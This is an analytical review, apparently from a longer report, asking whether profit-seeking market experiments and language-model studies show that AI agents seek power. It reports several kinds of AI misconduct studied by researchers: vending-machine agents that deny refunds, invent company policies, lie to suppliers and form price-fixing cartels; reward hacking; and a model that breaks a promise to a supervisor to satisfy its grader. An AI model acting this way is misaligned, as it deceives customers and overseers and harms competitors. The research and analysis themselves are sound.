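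Soltes and Jung tested 20 commercially available models, including Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2. Some agents ran a vending machine alone, while others shared a market in groups of four and could email one another. The researchers found a "broad pattern" of misconduct. Agents denied refunds by calling defects normal variation, invented company policies to avoid processing returns, and fixed prices. Three agents formed a cartel they named the Bay Street Triumvirate. When one member discovered that another was undercutting the agreed prices, it called this a "declaration of war" and the cartel broke up.

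So models can form cartels without being told to beat their competitors, which makes it less likely that the wording of the Arena prompt caused all the collusion there. The Gazette gives no comparable example of exclusion, such as an agent trying to bankrupt a competitor or control its supplies. It also doesn't report rates of misconduct or compare models. A pattern across 20 models could mean that nearly all of them misbehaved occasionally or that a few did constantly, and these would have quite different implications for a theory about agents in general.

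Soltes considers the misconduct unambiguously deliberate and aimed at profit, and thinks some of the reasoning logs resemble the "guilty mind" that criminal law requires. The logs are good evidence that the models knew what they were doing but, as with any stated motive, weaker evidence of why they did it.

The researchers charged the agents for the text they produced, including their reasoning, on top of a daily fee of $2. Some agents at first considered each refund request carefully, but after concluding that thinking about refunds cost money, they dismissed most requests, often without reading them. This explanation could be tested by making thinking free. If the agents were really saving money, they should then consider requests more carefully. Saving money on reasoning is a fairly general instrumental goal, but it has nothing to do with power over anyone else.

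### What changed between models

Each new model had much the same job in Vending-Bench, but more capable models did not seek power more consistently. They should have if the logic of the job were enough to produce power-seeking. The behavior that Andon Labs saw in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview largely disappeared in Opus 4.8 and partly returned in Fable 5. Cartels formed in all of Opus 5's games but in none of Opus 5.5's. GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest single-player score in September, never lied, while the less successful GPT-6 Sol became the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers.

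Training is the most likely source of these differences. Andon Labs argues that models misbehave if their training rewards it, and then rationalize it. This is a guess about other companies' training, and nobody has tested it by retraining one of these models. The final version of Mythos Preview did better on related traits in Anthropic's internal tests than the version that threatened its competitor, so Anthropic had reason to expect it to behave somewhat better. But Andon Labs never tested the final version in the Arena, and good results elsewhere may not carry over. TechFeed notes that days before reports of Opus 5's cartels appeared, Anthropic had described the model as having the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models.

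Opus 5.5's behavior fits Thorstad's distinction between what would help an agent and what the agent will pursue. The model repeatedly recognized collusion as an option and declined it, though it kept lying to suppliers and refusing refunds. It also earned less than Opus 5 in the single-player game ($9,235 compared with $11,182), but its refusal to collude can't be the reason, because that game had nobody to collude with.

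## How often people and real firms try to exclude rivals

The language models that ran vending machines fixed prices more often than they tried to control or remove a competitor. People and firms are a useful comparison because they also seek profit in many ways. In laboratory markets, people rarely started a predatory price war when they had to think of it themselves, but they often fought competitors when the experiment made fighting an obvious option or made it free. Real firms cut prices when a competitor arrives, and sometimes earlier, but it is usually hard to tell why.

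### A market designed for predation

In 1985, the economists Mark Isaac and Vernon Smith published an experiment designed to make predation as likely as possible. They reasoned that if predation is a human trait, it should show up in a laboratory (Smith and Isaac 1991, *In Search of Predatory Pricing*). Volunteers ran two firms and earned money according to their profits. The large firm had lower costs than the small one and twice as much starting money to cover losses. Some sessions also had an entry cost that a firm couldn't recover, which discouraged it from leaving and coming back.

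*Antitrust*, Wellford's (1993) survey of laboratory results for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), lists the profits the large firm could earn. It earned $1.99 a period if it set a fairly high price and the small firm followed. It could earn at most $0.88 a period while pricing low enough to drive the small firm out, and $3.42 once it was alone. It therefore earned at least $1.11 a period less than the $1.99 during predation and $1.43 more as a monopolist. At the minimum cost, four periods of monopoly would have made up for a five-period price war.

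None of the ten experiments produced predation. In most of them, the large firm set the price, the small firm followed, and both made money. Telling participants each other's costs didn't change this, nor did trying to make them more competitive. Finally, Isaac and Smith had an accomplice run the large firm and keep its prices at predatory levels. The small firm left the market, so predation could work there even though the real participants hadn't tried it.

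They may have judged it too risky, since nobody could be sure how long the small firm would hold out, or they may never have thought of it. Wellford describes another experiment, by Davis and Williams, in which two low-cost sellers could have raised the market price by holding back some of the ten units they had between them. They offered fewer than nine units in only 8 of 146 periods. People can easily overlook market power they already have, so they may also overlook a way to get more of it.

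### Knowing when to fight

Later experiments found predation after changing the rules. Harrison (1988) used Isaac and Smith's costs but gave participants practice in other markets first and let them choose among several markets. He reported predation, but in only one session. Goeree and Gomez repeated the experiment three times and found no predation, according to *Predatory Pricing: Rare Like a Unicorn?*, a 2008 handbook chapter by Gomez, Goeree and Holt. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) say predatory pricing is surprisingly difficult to produce in the laboratory.

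Goeree and Gomez then simplified the design so that firms chose their prices after seeing who had entered, which produced predation in most markets. The change makes fighting much cheaper. A baker who has to set prices before knowing whether a competitor will open must charge low prices every month to be ready for a fight, even when nobody comes. If he sees the competitor first, he can charge the monopoly price until one opens.

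Participants also readily fought entrants in a version of Selten's chain-store game. In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing* (Jung, Kagel and Levin, 1994), one monopolist faced a series of different entrants over eight periods. As in Kreps and Wilson's model, entrants didn't know whether the monopolist was "strong" and gained from fighting, or "weak" and earned more in any single period by giving way. Many weak monopolists fought every entrant in the early periods, as they would if they wanted later entrants to think they were strong.

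However, weak monopolists also fought in sessions where the experimenters hadn't created any strong ones. Participants may still have been unsure about one another, suspecting, for instance, that some people enjoy a fight. Jung and colleagues also rejected several specific predictions of Kreps and Wilson's model. The fighting looks like an attempt to build a reputation, but the participants probably weren't making the calculations the model assumes.

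The participants also didn't have to come up with predation themselves, because each player had only two actions and one of the monopolist's was to fight. Wellford explains that they saw only a small table of payoffs and labels such as "player A", with no mention of a market, and finds it unclear how the results of such an abstract game carry over to a market. Isaac and Smith's participants had to find a predatory strategy among many possible prices and quantities, and with only one competitor, they had no later entrants to deter.

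An experiment that offers fighting as an option can show whether people will use an exclusionary strategy, but it reveals little about whether they would look for one on their own.

### A price cut that costs nothing

In *Hunting Unicorns?*, Edlin, Roux and colleagues (2019) studied a market in which the incumbent could exclude a rival without sacrificing any profit. At the University of Hamburg, 228 students played seven rounds of four periods each. In each round, students were randomly assigned a role and faced a new opponent who knew nothing about their past decisions.

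The incumbent could make a unit for 20, and its potential rival could make one for 30. At a price of p, customers bought 80 − p units in total, all from the cheaper firm. Being in the market cost each firm 250 a period, and a firm that stayed out earned 50. Without a rival, the incumbent earns the most by charging 50, which gives it a profit of (50 − 20) × (80 − 50) − 250 = 650. The rival needs a price of about 37 to earn as much in the market as outside it. If the rival enters, the incumbent can charge around 30 and take all the customers while still covering its unit cost. A rival that expects this should stay out, and the incumbent can keep charging 50.

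With no restrictions on pricing, 83 per cent of incumbents' prices before entry were exactly 50. After entry, incumbents' average price fell to 34.9, and 75 per cent of their prices were 37 or lower. Nobody charged less than 20. Entrants lost an average of 235 a period while competing with an incumbent, and 57 of the 93 that entered in the second or third period later left. Incumbents that outlasted a rival then raised their average price to 50.7. The share of rivals that entered fell from 96 per cent in the first round to 42 per cent in the last.

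The researchers tested three alternative rules with other groups of students. The first banned a dominant firm from responding to entry with a price below its own unit cost, roughly as US law does. The second banned the surviving firm from raising its price after a rival left. The third banned a dominant firm from cutting its price by more than 20 per cent in response to entry.

| Rule | Rivals that entered in the second period | Incumbents' prices of 37 or less after entry |
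|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 52% | 75% |
| No pricing below own cost | 45% | 69% |
| No price rise after a rival leaves | 61% | 66% |
| No cut of more than 20 per cent | 73% | 50% |

More rivals entered when the rules protected them from deep price cuts, so fear of such cuts had probably kept some out. The ban on pricing below cost made little difference, since incumbents didn't need to price that low.

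Edlin and colleagues call these prices exclusionary because of their effect. They avoid the word "predatory" because the incumbents didn't have to sacrifice any profit. A price just low enough to undercut the rival would have been the incumbent's best choice even if the rival had been certain to stay, so most of these cuts aren't evidence of power-seeking by Ordover and Willig's standard. About a quarter of the prices were below the rival's unit cost of 30. The lowest of these may have involved a sacrifice, but a price of 29 could be ordinary undercutting of a rival that charges 30.

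The rule against later price rises is a rough test of motive, because it makes a rival's exit less valuable. An incumbent that has cut its price to 35 and driven out its rival can then earn only 425 a period under the rule, instead of 650. If incumbents had cut their prices mainly to earn monopoly profits later, the rule should have made them do it much less often. But the share of exclusionary prices fell only from 75 to 66 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test is only rough because an incumbent is better off without a competitor even at the capped price.

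Firms might also keep rivals out by building spare capacity, as in the example of the cinema's second screen. *Forward induction and the excess capacity puzzle* (Brandts, Cabrales and Charness, 2003) notes that there is little evidence that real incumbents build spare capacity to deter entry. It also reports a laboratory game inspired by Bagwell and Ramey's model of large entrants. The incumbent tended to keep the market, even though a plausible theory predicted that it would lose it.

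### The argument over Standard Oil

The longest dispute about real firms concerns Standard Oil, which the Supreme Court ordered broken up in 1911. McGee found no systematic predatory pricing in the trial record. Econlib's *Why Predatory Pricing Is Highly Unlikely*, which is sympathetic to him, goes further and states that the record contained no evidence of predatory pricing.

Although McGee studied only one company, his reading of the trial record was very influential. Giocoli explains that Robert Bork and Ward Bowman relied on only two authorities, McGee and Aaron Director, when they attacked American antitrust policy in *Fortune*. Their attack was one of the Chicago school's first public campaigns on the subject. In 2007, James Dalton and Louis Esposito went through the same trial record and reported considerable evidence of predatory pricing.

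The Standard Oil record is hard to interpret, partly because witnesses who lost their businesses had reason to blame the company, and the company had reason to describe its prices as ordinary competition.

Even if McGee was right about prices, Standard may have excluded competitors by raising their shipping costs. Elizabeth Granitz and Benjamin Klein argued in 1996 that Standard gained its dominance by helping the railways enforce a cartel. In their account, Standard controlled how much oil each railway carried, and in return it could ship its own oil on better terms than other refiners. Higher shipping costs made competing refineries less profitable, so their owners were more willing to sell to Standard.

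### Airlines before and after a rival arrives

Some of the clearest modern cases of price cuts against entrants come from airlines. In the 1990s, American Airlines usually charged high fares to and from its hub at Dallas/Fort Worth. According to Edlin and colleagues, it cut fares and added capacity when low-cost airlines arrived, then reduced flights and raised fares again after those airlines left. The US Department of Justice sued for predatory pricing and lost, because the courts found that American's prices were above its costs. Northwest Airlines drove Spirit off two Detroit routes with deep price cuts.

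These cases show that low prices are sometimes followed by a competitor's exit and then high prices, but they can't show how often this happens. Competitors and governments sue when they think they can win, so weak cases and those where a competitor gave up quickly are less likely to reach court. A company that stayed out of a market because it feared a price war has no failed business to sue over. But a struggling company may sue a more efficient one simply for charging less. The share of plaintiffs who win doesn't measure how often the pattern occurs either, because it depends on what the law requires them to prove.

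Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson avoided this problem in 2008 by studying every route where a particular threat appeared. When Southwest Airlines already served the airport at one end of a route and then began flying from the airport at the other end, it became much more likely to start flying between them. Other airlines cut their fares significantly at that point, but only on the threatened routes. More than half of Southwest's total effect on their fares came before it flew the route.

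The timing suggests deterrence, but an airline might cut its fares early even if it were certain that Southwest would come. Cheaper tickets could encourage travellers to join its frequent-flyer programme and keep flying with it once Southwest arrived. An airline may also have already been losing passengers, if Southwest's new service let them make the same journey by changing planes. Goolsbee and Syverson considered the evidence mixed on whether the airlines were trying to keep Southwest out or preparing for its arrival.

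Glenn and Sara Ellison developed a test for separating these motives in a 2011 study of drugs about to lose patent protection. Generic manufacturers will probably ignore a very small market and enter a very large one whatever the incumbent does, so incumbents have the most reason to deter entry in medium-sized markets. If incumbents respond only to market size, their behavior should change steadily from small markets to large ones. The Ellisons found some evidence of a different pattern, in which incumbents in medium-sized markets advertised less before their patents expired. Advertising a drug can also create demand for its generic versions, so advertising less can make entry less attractive.

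Andrew Sweeting, James Roberts and Chris Gedge (2020) applied similar reasoning to Southwest. They found that fare cuts fitted a version of Milgrom and Roberts's limit-pricing model in which the incumbent signals its costs repeatedly. Incumbents cut fares most on routes where Southwest had an intermediate chance of entering. This is better evidence of deterrence than the fare cuts alone, because an airline that only wanted loyal customers should have cut fares most where entry was most likely. But the evidence is still indirect, and incumbents' costs or the mix of passengers might also differ on those routes.

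### What holds firms back

Incumbents sometimes fight entrants but often leave them alone. British shipping companies formed cartels on many routes between 1879 and 1929. When a new company began sailing on a route, the cartel could start a price war or let the newcomer join. Scott Morton (1997) found that cartels were more likely to fight entrants that were small, inexperienced or short of money. This fits the long-purse theory, and cartel members also wrote to each other that they intended to drive entrants out.

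Podolny and Scott Morton (1999) found that cartels were also about 40 per cent less likely to fight a new company if its owner had high social status. The cartel's members may have trusted such owners to keep an agreement, which would have made admitting them more profitable than fighting them. They may also have been reluctant to ruin someone they might meet socially. Neither reason would apply to a simulated firm that is given only prices and costs.

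Concern for fairness can also restrain people in the laboratory. Wellford cites a bargaining experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer in which participants used an advantage less fully when they got it by chance than when they earned it in a simple game. Isaac and Smith's large firms might have been gentler for this reason. But the Hamburg students also got the stronger position by chance, and most of them still set prices that left the entrant with a loss. Fairness probably matters more when exclusion requires a deliberate sacrifice than when it requires only an ordinary price cut.

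The law discourages some kinds of exclusion much more than others. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Brooke Group*, a plaintiff alleging predatory pricing in the United States has had to show that the firm priced below cost and could later recover its losses. An efficient incumbent can therefore usually undercut a less efficient rival legally. European courts have been stricter in a few cases. In one, they ruled against a shipping group with over 90 per cent of its market that had selectively cut prices to eliminate a competitor, even though those prices were not below cost.

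The American approach partly reflects a belief that predation is uncommon. Comanor and Frech trace an influential legal rule, which compares price with cost, to the view that firms rarely attempt predation, rarely succeed, and are hard to identify when they do. They argue that the rule should be only one form of inquiry, neither necessary nor decisive. The belief that predation is uncommon is hard to check against court records, because a rule that makes cases hard to win also discourages people from bringing them.

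People also respond differently to the same penalty. In an experiment by Gerety that Wellford describes, university students and prisoners were about equally willing to fix prices when there was no punishment. When the experimenter added a random fine, the students focused on its size and the prisoners on the low chance of getting caught. The experiment was about collusion, but a firm considering predation takes a similar risk.

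A firm also consists of many people whose interests differ from its own. A manager who proposes a price war has to explain this year's losses and may change jobs before the monopoly profits arrive. A sales director with a bonus for market share might start the same war without caring whether it ever becomes profitable. A firm's choice to exclude rivals or not may therefore reflect its employees' incentives rather than a judgment about long-run profit. This makes firms poor stand-ins for the single agent with a single goal in Bostrom's argument.

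### What pricing software could change

Some legal scholars argue that software weakens these restraints. Christopher Leslie's *Predatory Pricing Algorithms* (2023) and Thomas Cheng and Julian Nowag's *Algorithmic Predation and Exclusion* (2023) dispute the assumption that predation costs too much to be worthwhile.

One argument is that software can aim low prices at a competitor's customers. Suppose a chain of bakeries sells 900 loaves a day for 5 each, and a competitor sells 100. A loaf costs the chain 3, so its profit is 1,800 a day. If it cuts its price to 2.50 for everyone and takes over the whole market, it loses 500 a day, which leaves it 2,300 worse off. If its app instead offers the 2.50 price only to the competitor's customers, and they all switch, it loses 50 a day on those 100 loaves and still makes 1,800 from everyone else. McGee's point that the larger firm loses more in a price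 war then no longer applies.

Targeting also makes predation harder to detect. The chain's average price is still 4.75, well above its cost, so a court comparing the two would find nothing wrong unless it looked at the discounted sales separately. But the chain has to know who its competitor's customers are and keep its own customers from finding the discount code. If half of its own customers used the code, the chain would lose 225 a day on their loaves and forgo 900 a day in profit.

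Leslie also argues that an algorithm can make a threat more credible. A manager might give up after three months of losses, but a program will keep matching and undercutting a competitor's prices until somebody changes it. A firm using one would be like the crude chain store that always fights. The threat works only if competitors know what the program will do and believe that its owner won't change it.

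Evidence from software in use mostly concerns high prices. In a 2020 paper, Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied German petrol stations, where pricing software had become widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations used it, so they looked for sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Stations that apparently adopted the software raised their margins by about 9 per cent on average, but only if they had competitors nearby. Where two stations competed, margins didn't change if only one adopted it, but rose by 28 per cent if both did.

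The increase took about a year to appear, which fits the idea that the algorithms gradually learned to avoid undercutting each other. The increase isn't evidence of exclusion, since it depended on both stations staying in business. If stations that adopted the software alone had often started price wars, margins in those markets should have fallen, at least for a while. The average could still hide a few price wars, and the study wasn't designed to test whether any station closed because of a competitor's algorithm.

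A price war over nappies is closer to what Leslie, Cheng and Nowag describe. The journalist Brad Stone reported that around 2010, executives at Quidsi, which owned Diapers.com, noticed Amazon's nappy prices changing soon after their own. They concluded that Amazon was using software to track their prices, and estimated that Amazon was on course to lose $100 million on nappies in three months. Amazon then bought Quidsi. A price war can make a competitor cheaper to buy, although McGee treated buying a competitor as an alternative to fighting it. The loss estimate came from Quidsi, however, and doesn't show how much Amazon would have charged if Quidsi had been certain to survive.

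### The US case against Amazon

The FTC and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023, accusing it of illegally maintaining monopolies over online shopping and the services it sells to merchants. They allege that Amazon penalizes merchants who offer lower prices on other websites, such as by making their products harder to find. A competing website that charges merchants lower fees would then struggle to attract customers with lower prices. They also allege that Amazon's software copies other shops' discounts so quickly that those shops gain few customers from them. If these claims are true, Amazon excludes competitors mainly by limiting how many customers they can win with low prices, and would rarely need to sell below cost.

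The best-known algorithm in the FTC's antitrust case against Amazon is Project Nessie. Marianas Variety's *US judge sets October 2026 trial for FTC antitrust suit against Amazon* quotes the FTC's allegation that this secret program identified products for which other shops would follow Amazon's price increases, and that it took over a billion dollars from American consumers. Amazon says that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" the tool and that it stopped using it years ago. According to Amazon, the tool was meant to keep automatic price matching from pushing prices down to unsustainable levels.

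Even on the FTC's account, Nessie is closer to tacit collusion than to exclusion, because it could make money only if competitors stayed in the market and copied its price increases. The alleged treatment of merchants and the copying of discounts are more relevant to whether a firm uses software to keep its competitors weak.

So far the court has ruled only on preliminary questions, not on whether Amazon's software excluded anyone. In 2024, Judge John Chun let the federal claims and many of the state claims proceed but dismissed some others. Amazon pointed out that the court had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true, according to Fortune (2024). In March 2025, the court permanently dismissed New Jersey's and Pennsylvania's state-law claims over the alleged price-raising project, Law360 reported. The following month, it found that the FTC had the authority to bring the case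 directly in federal court.

The trial is due to begin on March 29, 2027 (MLex, *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*). Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that the FTC and Amazon have disputed whether to keep that date, because a California judge considers the planned January start of a separate state trial unrealistic. The FTC and 22 states brought another case in August 2026, but it concerns what Amazon charged for advertising (Selyukh, 2026, *The U.S. sues Amazon again*).

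## From market agents to general agents

Using a pricing program that bankrupts its rivals as evidence about AI systems in general takes an argument with five premises:

1. Agents that pursue profit exclude rivals when exclusion pays.
2. They do it for the power it brings, and not as a by-product of ordinary competition.
3. Agents with other final goals would do the same.
4. The tendency survives law, oversight and the agent's other values.
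5. It extends from power over a market to power over people.

If one of these premises is false, general agents might still seek power, but market experiments would give little reason to expect it. Even someone who is 80 per cent confident of each premise, given the ones before it, should be only about 33 per cent confident of all five.

### Exclusion, and exclusion for power

*Algorithmic Predation* provides the best evidence that profit-driven agents exclude rivals when doing so is profitable. Its firms learned to do this from profit alone. But Isaac and Smith's volunteers never started a price war, though one would have been profitable, and the language models in Vending-Bench mostly chose cartels. These cases are consistent with a narrower claim, that agents capable of finding exclusion will use it when it earns more than the alternatives, including collusion. That claim is easier to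 defend, but it adds little to the truism that competent profit-seekers do what is profitable.

It is harder to establish whether agents harm their rivals to gain power. The best evidence comes from Leibo and colleagues' apple-collecting agents, which fired more when removing the other agent was worth more. But the firms in *Algorithmic Predation* could learn a price schedule that contained no information about rivals, and the agents in Vending-Bench Arena had instructions to beat their competitors, which gave them a reason to do harm for its own sake.

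The agent's motive matters a great deal for what the experiment implies about other settings, even if it makes no difference to the baker who goes bankrupt. A fixed price schedule is useless outside its own market, but an agent that has learned to get rid of whoever is in its way could do the same almost anywhere.

### Profit is already a resource

Money is a standard example of a convergent instrumental goal. Omohundro's chess robot could use it, and Tarsney suggests that all the plausible convergent goals may be forms of power or ways of getting power. So an agent told to maximize profit already has a resource as its final goal. When it removes a competitor, it gains control over prices, which is one kind of power, to get money, which is another.

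The removal can still be an instrumental goal. But convergence is the claim that agents will pursue resources even if their final goals have nothing to do with resources, and an agent that wants money for its own sake can't provide evidence of that. Similarly, a study of misers alone couldn't show whether people with different ambitions all end up wanting money.

People who tell agents to maximize profit usually want the profit for the sake of something else. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means. They give a simple example in which even slightly confusing the two leads to severe misalignment. An instruction to maximize profit can treat a means entirely as an end. A baker may want to pay her rent, retire at sixty and stay on good terms with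 her neighbours. A program that bankrupts one of those neighbours and earns her 3,500 a month has followed her instruction while ignoring most of what she wanted.

Ruthless behavior by a profit-driven agent may show only that someone gave it the wrong goal. If so, a better description of what the owner wants would help. Instrumental convergence would be harder to fix, because it predicts that agents will seek power even when their final goals look harmless.

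Market experiments are worth running because companies will tell agents to maximize profit, and the experiments are a good way to find out what those agents will do. But they test only one goal, and instrumental convergence is a claim about agents with many different goals.

### The same price war under different goals

Changing the goal alone can change whether exclusion is worthwhile. The bakery in the first price-war example earns 2,000 a month alongside a rival, loses 1,000 a month during the war and earns 3,500 a month alone. Suppose there is now only a 70 per cent chance that the rival closes after three months, and that otherwise the bakery gives up after six months and goes back to sharing the market.

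| What happens | Bakery's profit over two years |
|---|---|
| No price war | 48,000 |
| Price war, rival closes | 70,500 |
| Price war, rival holds out | 30,000 |

The war has an expected profit of 0.7 × 70,500 + 0.3 × 30,000 = 58,350, so an agent that maximizes expected profit will fight. If the agent's goal is to make at least 40,000, it should leave the rival alone, because peace is certain to reach the target and war has a 30 per cent chance of missing it. If the target is 60,000, the agent should fight, because only a successful war can reach it. A fixed target removes the incentive to exclude rivals only if the agent can comfortably reach it without doing so.

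An agent that wants to deliver as many loaves as possible may also want its rival gone, because it could then serve the rival's customers. But it would have little use for the power to raise prices, because higher prices would reduce its deliveries. For an agent that wants satisfied customers, a monopoly could help or hurt. Monopoly profits could pay for better flour, but customers who preferred the other bakery might resent having to come to this one.

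This is a small-scale version of Tarsney's finding that we can't always rank an agent's options by power unless we know something about its final goals. The example doesn't refute convergence, though, because three of the five goals (profit, the high target and deliveries) give the agent some reason to exclude its rival. We need experiments to find out whether agents act on such reasons.

### Language models with many goals

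In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues built a test of this kind to find out whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The title refers to Bostrom's imaginary AI that values only paperclips. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks, each of which gives a model a goal and an obstacle. In one task, the model is organizing a climate conference and learns that influential sceptics plan to attend. It must say whether it would consider "indirect or subtle approaches" to handling them. Other tasks involve widening access to education or keeping a small team productive. A second language model then judges whether each answer shows deception, evasion of oversight or another behavior that instrumental convergence predicts.

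In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave these tasks to 16 successive versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies saved during training. The developers first trained the model to imitate example answers, then to produce the kind of answer that scored better in comparisons. Finally, they rewarded it for answers a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics and coding problems.

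| Stage of training | Answers judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 25.0% |
| After learning from comparisons | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% |

Most of the early rise came before reinforcement learning began, and the peak at step 200 may be partly noise, since the rate was 34.2 per cent only 25 steps earlier. The evidence for a fall over the whole of training is stronger. Between the first version and the last, 13 tasks changed from instrumental to not instrumental and 3 changed the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.02. A larger version of Olmo 3 also ended with a lower rate, 22.4 per cent compared with 35.5.

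These rates may be unreliable for two reasons. When a different model judged the same answers, the two judges agreed on 88 per cent of tasks at the end of training but only 55 per cent at the peak, little more than the 50 per cent expected from coin tosses. The researchers also cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words. If Olmo 3 learned to reason at greater length, later versions may have reached this limit more often before proposing anything, which would lower the rate even if the model's inclinations had not changed.

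Even if the fall is real, it is weak evidence about training for profit, because a market can directly reward an agent for excluding competitors. As Alparslan and colleagues note, a reward for a correct answer in mathematics gives a model little reason to acquire resources or deceive anyone.

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, kept the goals in the 76 tasks unchanged and added one of two short instructions. The first was to put uninterrupted completion of the objective first and preserve the ability to act. The second was to be transparent, accept being overridden and avoid deception. A 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open Chinese model, gave instrumental answers 81.7 per cent of the time with the first instruction and 2.8 per cent of the time with the second.

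The experiment had no neutral version, so it doesn't show what the goals do by themselves, and the first instruction comes close to asking for the behavior. But a change of 79 percentage points with the same goals suggests that a sentence about how to behave can matter far more than the goal. Models that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions changed much less, with the 30-billion-parameter one going from 60.0 to 25.4 per cent.

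InstrumentalEval can show that a model gives such answers under many goals, which a profit experiment cannot do. But InstrumentalEval can't show how much the goal matters, because the obstacle and the wording change along with the goal. The model also gives up nothing by writing that it would quietly manage the sceptics, whereas a price war means three months of losses.

Agents with different goals might also behave alike because they were trained on the same text. A language model's training data includes a lot of fiction about AI systems that seek power, as well as research on instrumental convergence. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) presents evidence that such text affects how aligned a model turns out, and that later training weakens the effect without removing it. A model told to run a conference and a model told to run a bakery might both seek power because of this shared text. This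 would be a kind of convergence, possibly just as dangerous, but it would have little to do with what helps either goal. One way to tell the difference is to make power useless for the goal. An agent that seeks power as a means should then stop seeking it, while one that is imitating a story may continue.

### Whether a habit learned in one place spreads

Market experiments would tell us much more if training an agent to exclude rivals also changed what it does elsewhere. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans tested something similar in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*. They rewarded a language model for its own payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The model learned to exploit its cooperative opponent. Afterwards it was also more selfish in other tests, including one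 in which a player decides how to divide money with somebody who has no say. The effect of the training spread beyond the original game, although keeping more of the money isn't the same as seeking power.

Studies differ on how far reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards by cheating, spreads to other behavior. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes work at Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became willing to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious people. The paper itself found no such extreme change when training used only reinforcement learning.

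*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model aims to do its task or to satisfy its grader, the automated process that scores its work in training. The two aims are hard to tell apart because a model that aims only to satisfy its grader behaves perfectly whenever the grader rewards good behavior. The study, by OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, tracked this second aim through a single training run.

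The researchers therefore changed what the model believed. They took a copy of OpenAI's o3 from late in a run that included no safety training, and trained it further on invented documents implying that graders reward finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. They trained a second copy to believe the reverse. Both copies then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The first copy broke its promise 87 per cent of the time, and the second 9 per cent. With a version from earlier in the run, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the effect of beliefs about the grader had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

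Like the earlier test, in which an agent is told that its rival has unlimited funding, this method doesn't rely on the model's own account of its motives.

Pleasing the grader resembles a convergent instrumental goal in that it helps with every task that has a grader. But Højmark and colleagues can't tell whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Seeking approval also differs from seeking power, because a model that wants approval will leave its rivals alone if it thinks the grader prefers that.

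Market experiments have this problem too. An agent might bankrupt its competitor because it thinks the experimenter is looking for ruthless business sense, or refrain because it suspects an ethics test. Researchers would learn little from either choice about what the agent would do for profit.

Reward-seeking doesn't grow in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3 and found no such effect. Alparslan and colleagues saw instrumental answers decline in the same model family, so both findings may reflect how its developers trained it.

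### Why varied training might matter

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. Such measurements could help explain why reward-seeking grew in o3 but not in Olmo 3. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, offers the hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, because what a model learns about pleasing graders in one task can carry over to others.

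Some invented numbers illustrate how this could happen. Suppose a model trains for ten steps on each of ten kinds of task, and each step that rewards a habit multiplies the odds of that habit by 1.1. A trick that works only in bread markets gets ten boosts, which multiply its odds by about 2.6. A general habit of removing obstacles that is useful in all ten tasks gets 100 boosts, which multiply its odds by about 13,800. If both habits started with odds of 1 to 1,000, the trick would still be rare after training, but the model would use the general habit about 93 per cent of the time.

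That calculation assumes that a boost in one kind of task strengthens the habit equally in all the others. If only a tenth of each boost carried over, the general habit would get the equivalent of 19 boosts in any one task, and the model would use it in that task only about 0.6 per cent of the time. The result therefore depends heavily on the degree of carry-over, which nobody has measured for excluding rivals.

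The result in *Physics of RL* depends on carry-over in the same way. If reasoning about reward initially gives a model an advantage and carries over at least as well as ordinary skills do, it comes to dominate once training covers enough different environments. The rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more environments are needed. The paper suggests in a footnote that much of the argument could also apply to instrumental power-seeking, if power is useful in a large enough share of training. That condition is harder to meet for power than for reward, because every reinforcement learning task has a reward, while some tasks, such as mathematics problems, have no rival to remove.

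There is some evidence that simple rules of this kind describe real training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to predict how behaviors spread during reinforcement learning from how common they were beforehand and how much more reward they earned. Across 318 runs, an equation based on the same idea predicted how much each part of the reward would rise, with a correlation of 0.79 between predictions and results. For a market, this suggests measuring, before any training, how often a model tries to exclude rivals, because training can't reward exclusion if the model never tries it.

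A trait can also spread without being useful. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies traits that training makes more common even though the reward doesn't target them. Suppose the simulated bakeries that bully their suppliers also happen never to run out of flour. Rewarding profit could make bullying more common even though the careful stock-keeping earned all the money. An experimenter who saw bullying increase in training might wrongly conclude that bullying had increased profits.

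### Law, oversight and other values

Even agents with a reason to seek power may have stronger reasons against it, as in Thorstad's example of the unrobbed bank and Claude Opus 5.5's repeated refusal to fix prices. If a habit of excluding competitors can spread from one setting to another, restraint can too. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios can instil beneficial traits that carry over to other domains and persist when someone tries to undermine them.

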